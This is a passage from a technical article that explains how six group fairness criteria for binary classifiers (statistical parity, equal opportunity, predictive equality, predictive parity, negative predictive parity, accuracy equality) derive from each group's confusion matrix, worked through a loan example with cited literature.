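# How Six Group Fairness Criteria Computed from the Confusion Matrix Relate to One Another

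## The confusion matrix of each group and the six criteria

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. Banks use such programs to predict which applicants will repay a loan, courts to predict which defendants will commit another crime, and employers to screen applications. A group fairness criterion requires one rate, such as the share of applicants whom the program approves, to be the same in two groups, such as women and men. Six of these criteria recur in the literature: statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity, negative predictive parity and accuracy equality. All six use the same four counts from each group, so they overlap and some of them can conflict.

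### Four counts per group

Researchers call one of the two classes positive and the other negative, without implying that either is good or bad. In the parole examples in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), failure on parole is the positive outcome because it is the event that motivates the prediction. A lender may choose either repayment or default as the positive class.

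Once the actual outcome is known, every prediction is one of four types. A true positive (TP) is an actual positive that the classifier predicted to be positive, and a false negative (FN) is an actual positive that it predicted to be negative. A false positive (FP) is an actual negative that it predicted to be positive, and a true negative (TN) is an actual negative that it predicted to be negative. The confusion matrix is the table of how many predictions there are of each type.

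Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, invent an example small enough to check by hand. A model predicts repayment for 100 people, 60 in an orange group and 40 in a blue group. The example specifies who would repay if everyone received a loan. A real lender does not learn this about the applicants it turns down, and would need data on far more people before drawing any conclusion.

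| | Orange, predicted to repay | Orange, predicted to default | Blue, predicted to repay | Blue, predicted to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | TP 28 | FN 12 | TP 8 | FN 12 |
| Would default | FP 8 | TN 12 | FP 4 | TN 16 |

Adding the two groups' matrices gives a matrix for the whole population, with 36 true positives, 24 false negatives, 12 false positives and 28 true negatives. Overall, the model correctly identifies 36 of the 60 people who would repay, or 60%. But it identifies 70% of them in the orange group and only 40% in the blue group, which is why each group is given its own matrix. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, treat a confusion matrix as eight counts, four per group, that add up to the size of the dataset. Defrance and De Bie (2023) divide each group's counts by the group's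 total, which shortens the algebra without changing any of the rates.

The criteria compare figures between the groups' confusion matrices, not within a single matrix. Berk and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical group of 1,000 women on parole, for whom the classifier misjudges 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. They note that fairness depends on whether each of these rates is the same for men, not on whether the two rates match each other.

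The six criteria are calculated from the eight counts alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such criteria oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, actual outcome and group, and not on the features or the model's internal structure. An outsider who has each group's predictions and outcomes can therefore check the criteria without access to the model. However, two systems that produce the same counts for different reasons get the same results.

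### The rates

Each rate is one or two cells divided by a larger total, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up these totals.

Some rates have the group's size, n, as their denominator. The base rate, p = (TP + FN)/n, is the share of the group that is actually positive, and it does not depend on the classifier. The selection rate, SR = (TP + FP)/n, is the share with a positive prediction, and accuracy, (TP + TN)/n, is the share with a correct prediction.

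Other rates divide by the size of an actual class. Among actual positives, the true positive rate is TPR = TP/(TP + FN) and the false negative rate is FNR = FN/(TP + FN). Among actual negatives, the false positive rate is FPR = FP/(FP + TN) and the true negative rate is TNR = TN/(FP + TN). Each pair sums to 1.

Two other rates measure how often each kind of prediction is right. The positive predictive value, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), is the share of predicted positives who are actually positive, and the negative predictive value, NPV = TN/(TN + FN), is the share of predicted negatives who are actually negative. Their complements are the false discovery rate, 1 − PPV, and the false omission rate, 1 − NPV.

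| Rate | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 40/60 = 0.67 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 12/40 = 0.30 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| True negative rate | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
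| False discovery rate | 8/36 = 0.22 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Negative predictive value | 12/24 = 0.50 | 16/28 = 0.57 |
| False omission rate | 12/24 = 0.50 | 12/28 = 0.43 |

These figures match those in Garg and colleagues except for the false positive rates, which their text reverses. It gives 0.2 for orange and 0.4 for blue, but the counts in their table yield 0.40 for orange and 0.20 for blue.

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as their numerator. In the orange group, 28 of the 40 people who would repay get a favourable prediction, so the true positive rate is 28/40. Of the 36 people who get a favourable prediction, 28 would repay, so the positive predictive value is 28/36. A creditworthy applicant has reason to care about the true positive rate, while the positive predictive value matters more to the lender.

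### The six definitions

Let Y be the actual outcome and Ŷ the prediction, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let A be the group. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = orange) is the probability of a positive prediction for a person in the orange group. In a finished table of counts, this is the share of the orange group predicted positive. The gap is a rate in the orange group minus the same rate in the blue group, and a criterion holds when its gap is zero.

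**Statistical parity** requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = orange) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue)

The gap in the loan example is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) credits the criterion to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. The criterion does not use the actual outcome Y. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group.

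**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = orange) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = blue)

Hardt and colleagues introduced the name "equal opportunity" in 2016. In one of their examples, people who will repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. The gap between the two groups' true positive rates is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

**Predictive equality** requires equal false positive rates:

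P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = orange) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = blue)

Here the gap is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The name comes from a study of pretrial detention by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. There, the criterion means that among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share in each racial group. A false positive means jailing one of these defendants. In the loan example, it means lending to someone who will default, so the false positive rate measures harm to defendants but something closer to a favour to borrowers.

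Hardt and colleagues had already combined equal opportunity with predictive equality under the name equalized odds, which the loan model fails on both counts.

**Predictive parity** requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = orange) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = blue)

The gap is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the criterion its standard definition. The company Northpointe had already used the term to defend COMPAS, its score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, after the news organisation ProPublica reported unequal error rates for black and white defendants.

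**Negative predictive parity** is the corresponding condition on negative predictions, equal negative predictive values:

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, A = orange) = P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, A = blue)

This is the only one of the six criteria with a negative gap in the loan example (0.50 − 0.57 = −0.07), because the model's predictions of default are correct slightly more often for blue applicants. Berk and colleagues treat this condition only together with predictive parity and call the pair conditional use accuracy equality. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), among other works, uses the separate name for this condition.

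**Accuracy equality** requires the same share of correct predictions:

P(Ŷ = Y | A = orange) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = blue)

The gap in accuracy is 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. Berk and colleagues call equal accuracy "overall accuracy equality" and add that people seldom use it because it treats true negatives and true positives as equally desirable. In the same paper, they define treatment equality as an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. In the loan example, that ratio is 12/8 = 1.5 for orange and 12/4 = 3 for blue. Unlike the six criteria, treatment equality compares a ratio that is not a probability and can exceed 1.

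Which group a gap disadvantages depends on its sign and on whether a positive prediction is favorable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compares a law school dataset, where a positive prediction means passing the bar exam, with two lending datasets, where it means default. A lower rate of positive predictions for a minority is therefore unfavorable to that minority in the law school data and favorable in the lending data.

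Real systems rarely produce a gap of exactly zero, so someone has to decide how small a gap counts as equal. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression model on records of 1,000 German loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. They accepted positive predictive values of 0.73 and 0.74 as equal but judged selection rates of 0.81 and 0.75 to be unequal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses a limit of 0.1 for statistical parity, which it describes as a research convention with no legal force. Verma and Rubin's selection rates would have passed under that limit. If the same limit were applied to all six criteria, the example loan model would satisfy negative predictive parity and accuracy equality but fail the other four.

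Most of these conditions predate their current names, and Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to research on educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Darlington defined a version of statistical parity as zero correlation between group and test score. In 1973 Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Linn described equal positive predictive values without advocating them. In 1976 Petersen and Novick added equal true negative rates, as well as the combination of equal positive and equal negative predictive values. Equal true negative rates are equivalent to predictive equality, because the false positive rate is 1 minus the true negative rate.

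### Clashing names

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, remark that the sheer number of proposed notions sometimes leads to confusion. The vocabulary makes it worse. Some of the duplication is harmless, with several names for one condition:

| Criterion | Other names | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | demographic parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rates | Berk and colleagues; Chouldechova |
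| Equal opportunity | false negative error rate balance; positive error balance | Verma and Rubin; *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* |
| Predictive equality | false positive error rate balance; false positive parity | Verma and Rubin; Defrance and De Bie |
| Predictive parity | outcome test; positive predictive parity | Verma and Rubin; Brzezinski and colleagues |
| Accuracy equality | overall accuracy equality | Berk and colleagues |
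| Equalized odds | error rate balance; conditional procedure accuracy equality | Chouldechova; Berk and colleagues |

Trouble also arises when one name has several meanings. Defrance and De Bie use "predictive equality" for equal false omission rates, which is the same as negative predictive parity because the false omission rate is 1 − NPV. They use "false positive parity" for the condition that Corbett-Davies and colleagues called predictive equality. The two definitions of "predictive equality" use different cells of the matrix, and in the loan example one gives a gap of 0.07 and the other a gap of 0.20. We therefore cannot apply a theorem about "predictive equality" from one paper to the other without checking the definition.

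"Predictive parity" has at least three meanings. Chouldechova, Verma and Rubin, and Garg and colleagues use it for equal positive predictive value (PPV) alone. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* requires both equal PPV and equal negative predictive value (NPV), and *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) also applies the term to both values. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention in a footnote that some writers use it for calibration of risk scores, which means that among people with the same score, the same share turns out positive in each group. Chouldechova explains that a calibrated score can still give the groups unequal PPVs once a court sets a threshold between high and low risk, because the groups may have different distributions of scores above the threshold.

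The name "equal opportunity" can apply to either class, depending on which outcome is coded as positive. Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion. Berk and colleagues code reoffending as positive, and so conclude that equality of opportunity would concern the people who did not reoffend. In their coding, this means an equal true negative rate, which is predictive equality. Defining equal opportunity by the true positive rate avoids the ambiguity, but the criterion may then concern an outcome nobody wants.

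Accuracy equality differs from "accuracy equity", a term that Dieterich and colleagues used in 2016 when black and white defendants had the same AUC. The AUC summarises how true and false positive rates trade off over all possible cut-offs of a score, and two groups can have the same AUC but different accuracy at the chosen cut-off.

### Gaps and ratios

Two rates can also be compared by dividing them instead of subtracting. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* presents all of its group criteria as ratios. Law also has a well-known ratio test, which the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes as the 80% rule for selection procedures. Under this rule, a selection rate for the unprivileged group below 0.8 times that of the privileged group indicates disparate impact. The loan model's ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, well below 0.8.

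For nonzero rates, the gap is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1, so either measure can be used to check whether a criterion holds. But the two can rank the severity of violations differently, because the gap also depends on how high the rates are. If h is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher, the gap is h(1 − r). For example, a system with selection rates of 0.60 and 0.45 has a larger gap than one with rates of 0.10 and 0.05 (0.15 against 0.05), but its ratio is closer to 1 (0.75 against 0.5).

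The same reversal appears in face recognition data. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compares five algorithms by their true positive rates for women and men. On Asian faces, the first algorithm recognised 65.00% of women and 79.78% of men, a gap of 14.78 percentage points and the worst of the five. The fifth recognised 90.00% of women and 96.78% of men, a gap of 6.78 points and the best of the five. Dividing the women's error rate by the men's gives the first algorithm a ratio of 35.00/20.22 = 1.73, the best of the five, and the fifth a ratio of 10.00/3.22 = 3.11, which ranks fourth. The paper also proposes measuring bias by the sample size a statistical test would need to detect the difference, which again ranks the fifth algorithm first.

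Error rates in this example are false negative rates. Dividing the true positive rates instead gives 65.00/79.78 = 0.81 for the first algorithm and 90.00/96.78 = 0.93 for the fifth, so the fifth is again the fairer one. The two ratios contradict each other although they come from the same counts. With gaps this cannot happen, because FNR = 1 − TPR and the 1 cancels:

FNR(orange) − FNR(blue) = −[TPR(orange) − TPR(blue)]

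In the loan example, the TPR and FNR gaps are −0.30 and 0.30. The two gaps always have the same size and opposite signs, so equal TPR and equal FNR are one criterion when measured as gaps. Their ratios are separate measures that agree only at exact equality, because the FNR ratio, (1 − TPR(orange))/(1 − TPR(blue)), can't be calculated from TPR(orange)/TPR(blue) alone. For example, true positive rates of 0.95 and 0.90 have a ratio of about 0.95 and would pass an 80% test, but the matching false negative rates, 0.05 and 0.10, differ by a factor of two. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* uses a TPR ratio for equal opportunity and an FNR ratio within equalized odds, so it gives the same equality two scores.

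Moving a cut-off affects selection rates in the same way. In a hypothetical test from *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014), 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. Lowering the pass mark reduces the failure rates to 5% and 13%. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, as if the disparity had grown, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09. The gap between the groups, which is the same for passing and failing, shrinks from 17 to 8 percentage points. Scanlan does not consider the gap a neutral measure, because it also changes systematically with how common the outcome is. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, likewise warn that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer or more common in both populations.

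Papers disagree on whether to compare groups by the difference between their rates or by the ratio. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) advises against ratios because they are very sensitive to imbalanced data and measure discrimination and reverse discrimination on different scales. It recommends a normalized difference but accepts a plain difference when the data are nearly balanced. Brzezinski and colleagues chose the plain difference for all six criteria, noting that it stays between −1 and 1 and leads to division by zero less often. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) favors ratios, arguing that a fixed difference understates disparity when rates are low. A difference of 0.01 is slight between rates of 0.50 and 0.51, but between 0.01 and 0.02 it means that one group bears twice the risk.

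That objection is valid for rare outcomes, and anyone auditing a system that seldom errs should also look at ratios and state which of the two complementary rates they used. The gap is better for working out how the criteria relate to one another, because it has the same size for a rate and its complement, so the two count as one condition.

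## The six criteria written in base rates and error rates

Each of the six criteria compares a different rate, but the rates are not independent. Dividing a group's four counts by the group's size gives four shares that sum to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Three well-chosen rates therefore determine the whole confusion matrix except the group's size, which none of the criteria uses. The most convenient three are the base rate p, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

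### Three numbers per group

The base rate divides the group into actual positives and actual negatives. The TPR then divides the actual positives by prediction, and the FPR does the same for the actual negatives:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | TP/n = p × TPR | FN/n = p × (1 − TPR) |
| Actually negative | FP/n = (1 − p) × FPR | TN/n = (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) |

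In the loan example, the orange group has p = 2/3, TPR = 0.70 and FPR = 0.40. The four shares are 0.467, 0.200, 0.133 and 0.200, and multiplying them by the group's 60 members gives the original counts of 28, 12, 8 and 12. The formulas work only when the base rate is strictly between 0 and 1, because a group with no actual positives has no TPR and one with no actual negatives has no FPR.

Other sets of three would also work. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, point out that the numbers of actual positives and actual negatives in a test set are the same for every classifier, so only two numbers in the matrix can vary independently. Different fields use different pairs of measures. Medicine uses the TPR and the true negative rate (TNR), called sensitivity and specificity, while information retrieval uses the TPR and the positive predictive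 value (PPV), called recall and precision.

TPR and FPR are useful for studying fairness criteria because each is measured within one actual class, so the size of that class cancels out. This separates the classifier's behavior from how common the outcome is. Chouldechova makes the same separation, treating fairness criteria as constraints on the confusion matrix and the base rate as a further constraint that the classifier's designers don't control.

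### Selection rate and accuracy

Adding the two cells with a positive prediction gives the selection rate:

SR = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Adding the two cells with a correct prediction gives accuracy:

Accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

For the orange group, the selection rate is 0.467 + 0.133 = 0.60 and accuracy is 0.467 + 0.200 = 0.67. The blue group has p = 0.50, TPR = 0.40 and FPR = 0.20, so its selection rate is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and its accuracy is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60.

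Both formulas are averages weighted by the base rate, so the selection rate always lies between the FPR and the TPR, and accuracy between the TNR and the TPR. The formulas share their first term, so finding more of the actual positives raises the selection rate and accuracy by the same amount. Wrongly flagging more of the actual negatives raises the selection rate by as much as it lowers accuracy.

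### The predictive values as odds

Dividing the true-positive cell by the selection rate gives the PPV:

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The base rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which makes its effect hard to see. Odds are easier to work with. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The odds that a positive prediction is right are simply TP/FP, because the shared denominator cancels, and the table of cells then gives

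PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [TPR/FPR]

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group is actually positive before anyone looks at the prediction. The second, which Hand and colleagues list as the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the classifier flags an actual positive than an actual negative. The equation is Bayes' rule written in odds. The same steps with TN/FN give the negative predictive value (NPV):

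NPV/(1 − NPV) = [(1 − p)/p] × [TNR/FNR]

The orange group's base-rate odds are 2 and its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, so the odds that a prediction of repayment is right are 3.5 and the PPV is 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. The blue group has base-rate odds of 1 and a likelihood ratio of 2, which give odds of 2 and a PPV of 0.67. The blue group's likelihood ratio is higher, so a prediction of repayment is stronger evidence about a blue applicant than about an orange one. But the prediction is correct less often for blue applicants, because a smaller share of them would repay.

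When the outcome is rare, low base-rate odds can make most positive predictions wrong, even with an excellent classifier. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, where about 1 transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. The likelihood ratio is 99, but the base-rate odds are 1/999, so the odds that a flagged transaction is fraudulent are about 0.1, which means about 91% of flagged transactions are legitimate.

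Solving the first odds equation for FPR, and writing TPR as 1 − FNR, produces the identity for which Chouldechova's paper is best known:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper states the conditions that p and PPV both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is 2 × (0.22/0.78) × 0.70 = 0.40 for the orange group and 1 × (0.33/0.67) × 0.40 = 0.20 for the blue group, and both values match the counts. The identity adds no information to the odds equation, but it is useful because it relates the base rate, PPV and both error rates in one equation. Chouldechova used it for the best-known proof that some of the criteria conflict when base rates differ.

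It also shows how large an imbalance to expect. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, or odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If a score had the same PPV and the same FNR for both groups, its FPR would have to be 1.04/0.64, or about 1.6, times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The identity can be solved for the base rate instead. Garg and colleagues write it as

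p = PPV × FPR / [PPV × FPR + (1 − PPV) × TPR]

An auditor who knows a group's PPV, TPR and FPR can therefore calculate its base rate if the classifier makes some false positives. If it makes none, PPV is 1 and FPR is 0, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the three rates don't determine the base rate.

### Splitting a gap into parts

Since p, TPR and FPR determine the selection rate, a gap in selection rates must come from gaps in those three numbers. In the loan example, the orange group has a higher base rate, TPR and FPR, and each raises its selection rate by a different amount.

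Demographers have solved the same problem for death rates. One population may have a higher death rate than another because people of a given age die more often or because more of its people are old. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for separating the two causes. It weights the difference in each age group's death rate by the average of that group's shares of the two populations, and the difference in shares by the average of the two death rates. Here, actual positives and actual negatives replace the age groups, and a positive prediction replaces death.

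The method depends on one fact about products. If each group's figure is a product of two numbers, the gap between the products is the average of the first number times the gap in the second, plus the average of the second times the gap in the first. Nothing is left over. For the first term of the selection rate, with Δ for the gap (orange minus blue) and a bar for the average of the two groups,

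Δ(p × TPR) = p̄ × ΔTPR + T̄P̄R̄ × Δp

The second term, (1 − p) × FPR, splits in the same way, except that its base-rate piece is negative because 1 − p falls when p rises. Collecting the pieces gives

ΔSR = p̄ × ΔTPR + (1 − p̄) × ΔFPR + (T̄P̄R̄ − F̄P̄R̄) × Δp

In the loan example, the average base rate is 0.583, the average TPR is 0.55 and the average FPR is 0.30. The three parts are:

- from the TPR gap, 0.583 × 0.30 = 0.175
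- from the FPR gap, 0.417 × 0.20 = 0.083
- from the base-rate gap, (0.55 − 0.30) × 0.167 = 0.042

They sum to the gap of 0.30. Most of the gap comes from the model's greater success at recognising orange applicants who would repay, and about a seventh comes from the difference in base rates.

The averages are a choice, and other weights also give an exact split. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, weight the TPR and FPR gaps by one group's base rate and the base-rate gap by the other group's TPR and FPR. Their result then depends on which group comes first:

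| Weights | TPR part | FPR part | Base-rate part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange base rate, blue TPR and FPR | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.300 |
| Blue base rate, orange TPR and FPR | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| Averages of both groups | 0.175 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.300 |

The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it. The base-rate parts in those two rows show how much the gap would shrink if one group's base rate changed to match the other's while its TPR and FPR stayed the same. The gap would shrink by 0.033 if the blue group's base rate rose to the orange group's level, and by 0.050 if the orange group's fell to the blue group's level. Averaging avoids treating one group as the standard. It makes little difference here, but when the groups are far apart, an auditor should report which weights they used. The split requires only the groups' rates, not individual records,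 which Oaxaca and Sierminska count as an advantage where privacy is a concern.

Accuracy splits in the same way once the TNR replaces the FPR. A higher FPR means a lower TNR, so the middle part changes sign:

ΔAccuracy = p̄ × ΔTPR − (1 − p̄) × ΔFPR + (T̄P̄R̄ − T̄N̄R̄) × Δp

The parts in the loan example are 0.175, −0.083 and −0.025, which sum to 0.067. The last part is negative because the model is right about actual negatives more often than about actual positives (an average TNR of 0.70 against an average TPR of 0.55), and the orange group has relatively fewer actual negatives. The model is much better at recognising orange applicants who would repay and clearly worse at recognising those who would default. These two differences largely cancel, so the small accuracy gap does not mean that the model treats the groups similarly.

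The same cancelling can make selection rates equal even when TPR and FPR differ between groups. Rivas and Frank construct an extreme case with a base rate of 1/2 in both groups. The classifier is right about everyone in one group (TPR 1, FPR 0) and wrong about everyone in the other (TPR 0, FPR 1). It selects half of each group, so statistical parity holds exactly, but the TPR gap is 1, the maximum possible.

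A milder version occurred in their experiments on census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a small neural network with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. Averaged over three runs, it still predicted a high income for men 10.0 percentage points more often than for women, but among people who did have a high income, it recognised men 8.7 points less often than women. The TPR part of the split favoured women, but the other two parts outweighed it. Rivas and Frank conclude that one cannot tell from a selection-rate gap which group has the higher TPR.

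The gap in PPV does not divide into a sum of this kind, but the odds divide into a product. The odds that a positive prediction is right are 3.5 for orange and 2 for blue, a ratio of 1.75. That ratio equals the ratio of the base-rate odds, times the ratio of the TPRs, divided by the ratio of the FPRs:

1.75 = 2 × 1.75 / 2

The orange group's higher base rate doubles its odds relative to the blue group's, and its higher FPR halves them. Predictive parity requires the whole expression to equal 1. For negative predictions, the corresponding ratio is 0.5 × 0.75/0.5 = 0.75, where the first 0.5 is the orange-to-blue ratio of the odds of being actually negative, 0.75 is the ratio of the TNRs, and the second 0.5 is the ratio of the FNRs.

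### What happens when only the base rate changes

Equal opportunity compares TPRs and predictive equality compares FPRs, so the base rate appears in neither. It appears in the formulas for the other four criteria. The following table keeps the orange group's TPR of 0.70 and FPR of 0.40 and changes only p:

| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | Accuracy | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
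| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

Any two rows can represent two groups with the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity and predictive equality hold between every pair of rows, and the other four criteria fail between every pair.

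The rows for 0.50 and 0.67, the base rates of the blue and orange groups, show what would happen if the lender raised the blue group's TPR to 0.70 and its FPR to 0.40 to match the orange group. The model would move closer to two of the four remaining criteria, with the gap in selection rates falling from 0.30 to 0.05 and the accuracy gap from 0.07 to 0.02. It would move further from the other two, with the gap in PPV growing from 0.11 to 0.14 and the gap in NPV from −0.07 to −0.17.

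The selection rate and accuracy change linearly with the base rate. Each additional point of base rate adds TPR − FPR to the selection rate, which is 0.30 of a point in the table, and TPR − TNR to accuracy, which is 0.10 of a point. So when two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection-rate gap is (TPR − FPR) × Δp. Garg and colleagues derive this formula, as does *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020). The better a classifier separates the two classes, the larger TPR − FPR is and the closer the selection-rate gap comes to the base-rate gap, and with a perfect classifier the two gaps are equal. If the classifier is equally good at recognising actual positives and actual negatives, TPR − TNR is zero and the base rate has no effect on accuracy.

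The predictive values follow a curve as the base rate changes. The slope of PPV at a given base rate is TPR × FPR/SR², which can be very large for a rare outcome. In the fraud example, if fraud doubled from 1 to 2 transactions in 1,000, the PPV would rise from 0.09 to 0.17. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) warn that small changes in the base rate can have large effects on PPV, particularly when the FPR is high. For rare outcomes, however, the slope formula implies that a high FPR makes the effect smaller. With an FPR of 0.40 instead of 0.01, the same doubling of fraud would raise the PPV only from 0.0025 to 0.0049.

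Base rates sometimes change after a system goes into use. Asiaee and Aryan imagine a hospital whose disease model met equalized odds on 2019 data. By 2023, the disease has become more common in one demographic group. If the symptoms of sick patients and of healthy patients have not changed within any group, each group's TPR and FPR stay the same. The model still meets equalized odds without adjustment, but its selection rates and predictive values have changed.

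An equal change in both groups' base rates can alter the gap between their selection rates. In the loan example, TPR − FPR is 0.30 for the orange group and 0.20 for the blue group. If both base rates rose by 0.10, the selection rates would become 0.63 and 0.32, and the gap would widen from 0.30 to 0.31. The gap would stay the same only if the blue group's base rate rose 1.5 times as much as the orange group's. Asiaee and Aryan prove that to meet statistical parity before and after such a change, a classifier must satisfy a condition of this kind, unless its predictions carry no information about the outcome.

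Real groups with different base rates usually also differ in TPR and FPR, even though the algebra can hold those rates fixed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways the data for two groups can differ. Equal TPRs and FPRs follow from the structure of the data in only one of them. In that case, people with the same actual outcome have the same distribution of features in both groups, and the model does not use group membership. Scores for people with the same outcome therefore have the same distribution in both groups, so a common cut-off produces the same TPR and FPR.

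If the model does use group membership, this equality generally no longer holds. If two loan applicants have identical records but one belongs to a group in which more people repay, an accurate model gives that applicant a higher probability of repaying. More members of that group therefore pass the cut-off, including more of those who will default, so that group's TPR and FPR both tend to be higher. In the loan example, the orange group has a higher repayment rate, TPR and FPR, although we cannot tell why from the counts alone.

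A model that ignores group membership can also have unequal error rates when the groups have different features. Suppose a score is the true probability of repayment in both groups, and the lender approves scores above 0.5. In one group, half the applicants score 0.2 and half score 0.9. In the other, half score 0.2 and half score 0.6. The base rates are 0.55 and 0.40, the TPRs are 0.82 and 0.75, and the FPRs are 0.11 and 0.33. Pfohl and colleagues therefore caution against treating unequal performance as proof of a badly fitted model, since even the best possible model for each group generally has unequal TPRs and FPRs. Splitting a gap into parts calls for the same caution, because the 0.042 in the loan example is the direct arithmetical effect of the base-rate gap, and whatever caused that gap may also have contributed to the 0.175 and the 0.083.

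## Criteria that turn into each other when labels are swapped

Several of the six criteria are the same condition applied to a rearranged confusion matrix. Swapping the two class labels exchanges true positives with true negatives and false positives with false negatives, which turns equal opportunity into predictive equality. Two other rearrangements, exchanging truth with prediction and exchanging false positives with true negatives, connect the rest. Each rearrangement applies to both groups' matrices at once.

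### Renaming the classes

The loan model treats repayment as the positive class. Suppose another analyst codes default as positive for the same 100 records. The applicants and predictions stay the same, but the 28 orange applicants correctly predicted to repay are now true negatives, and the 12 correctly predicted to default are true positives. The orange group's counts become TP 12, FN 8, FP 12 and TN 28. The blue group's become TP 16, FN 4, FP 12 and TN 8.

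| Rate with default as positive | Orange | Blue | Gap | The same rate with repayment as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 24/60 = 0.40 | 28/40 = 0.70 | −0.30 | 1 − selection rate |
| True positive rate | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 | −0.20 | True negative rate |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 0.30 | 12/20 = 0.60 | −0.30 | False negative rate |
| Positive predictive value | 12/24 = 0.50 | 16/28 = 0.57 | −0.07 | Negative predictive value |
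| Negative predictive value | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.11 | Positive predictive value |
| Accuracy | 40/60 = 0.67 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.07 | Accuracy |

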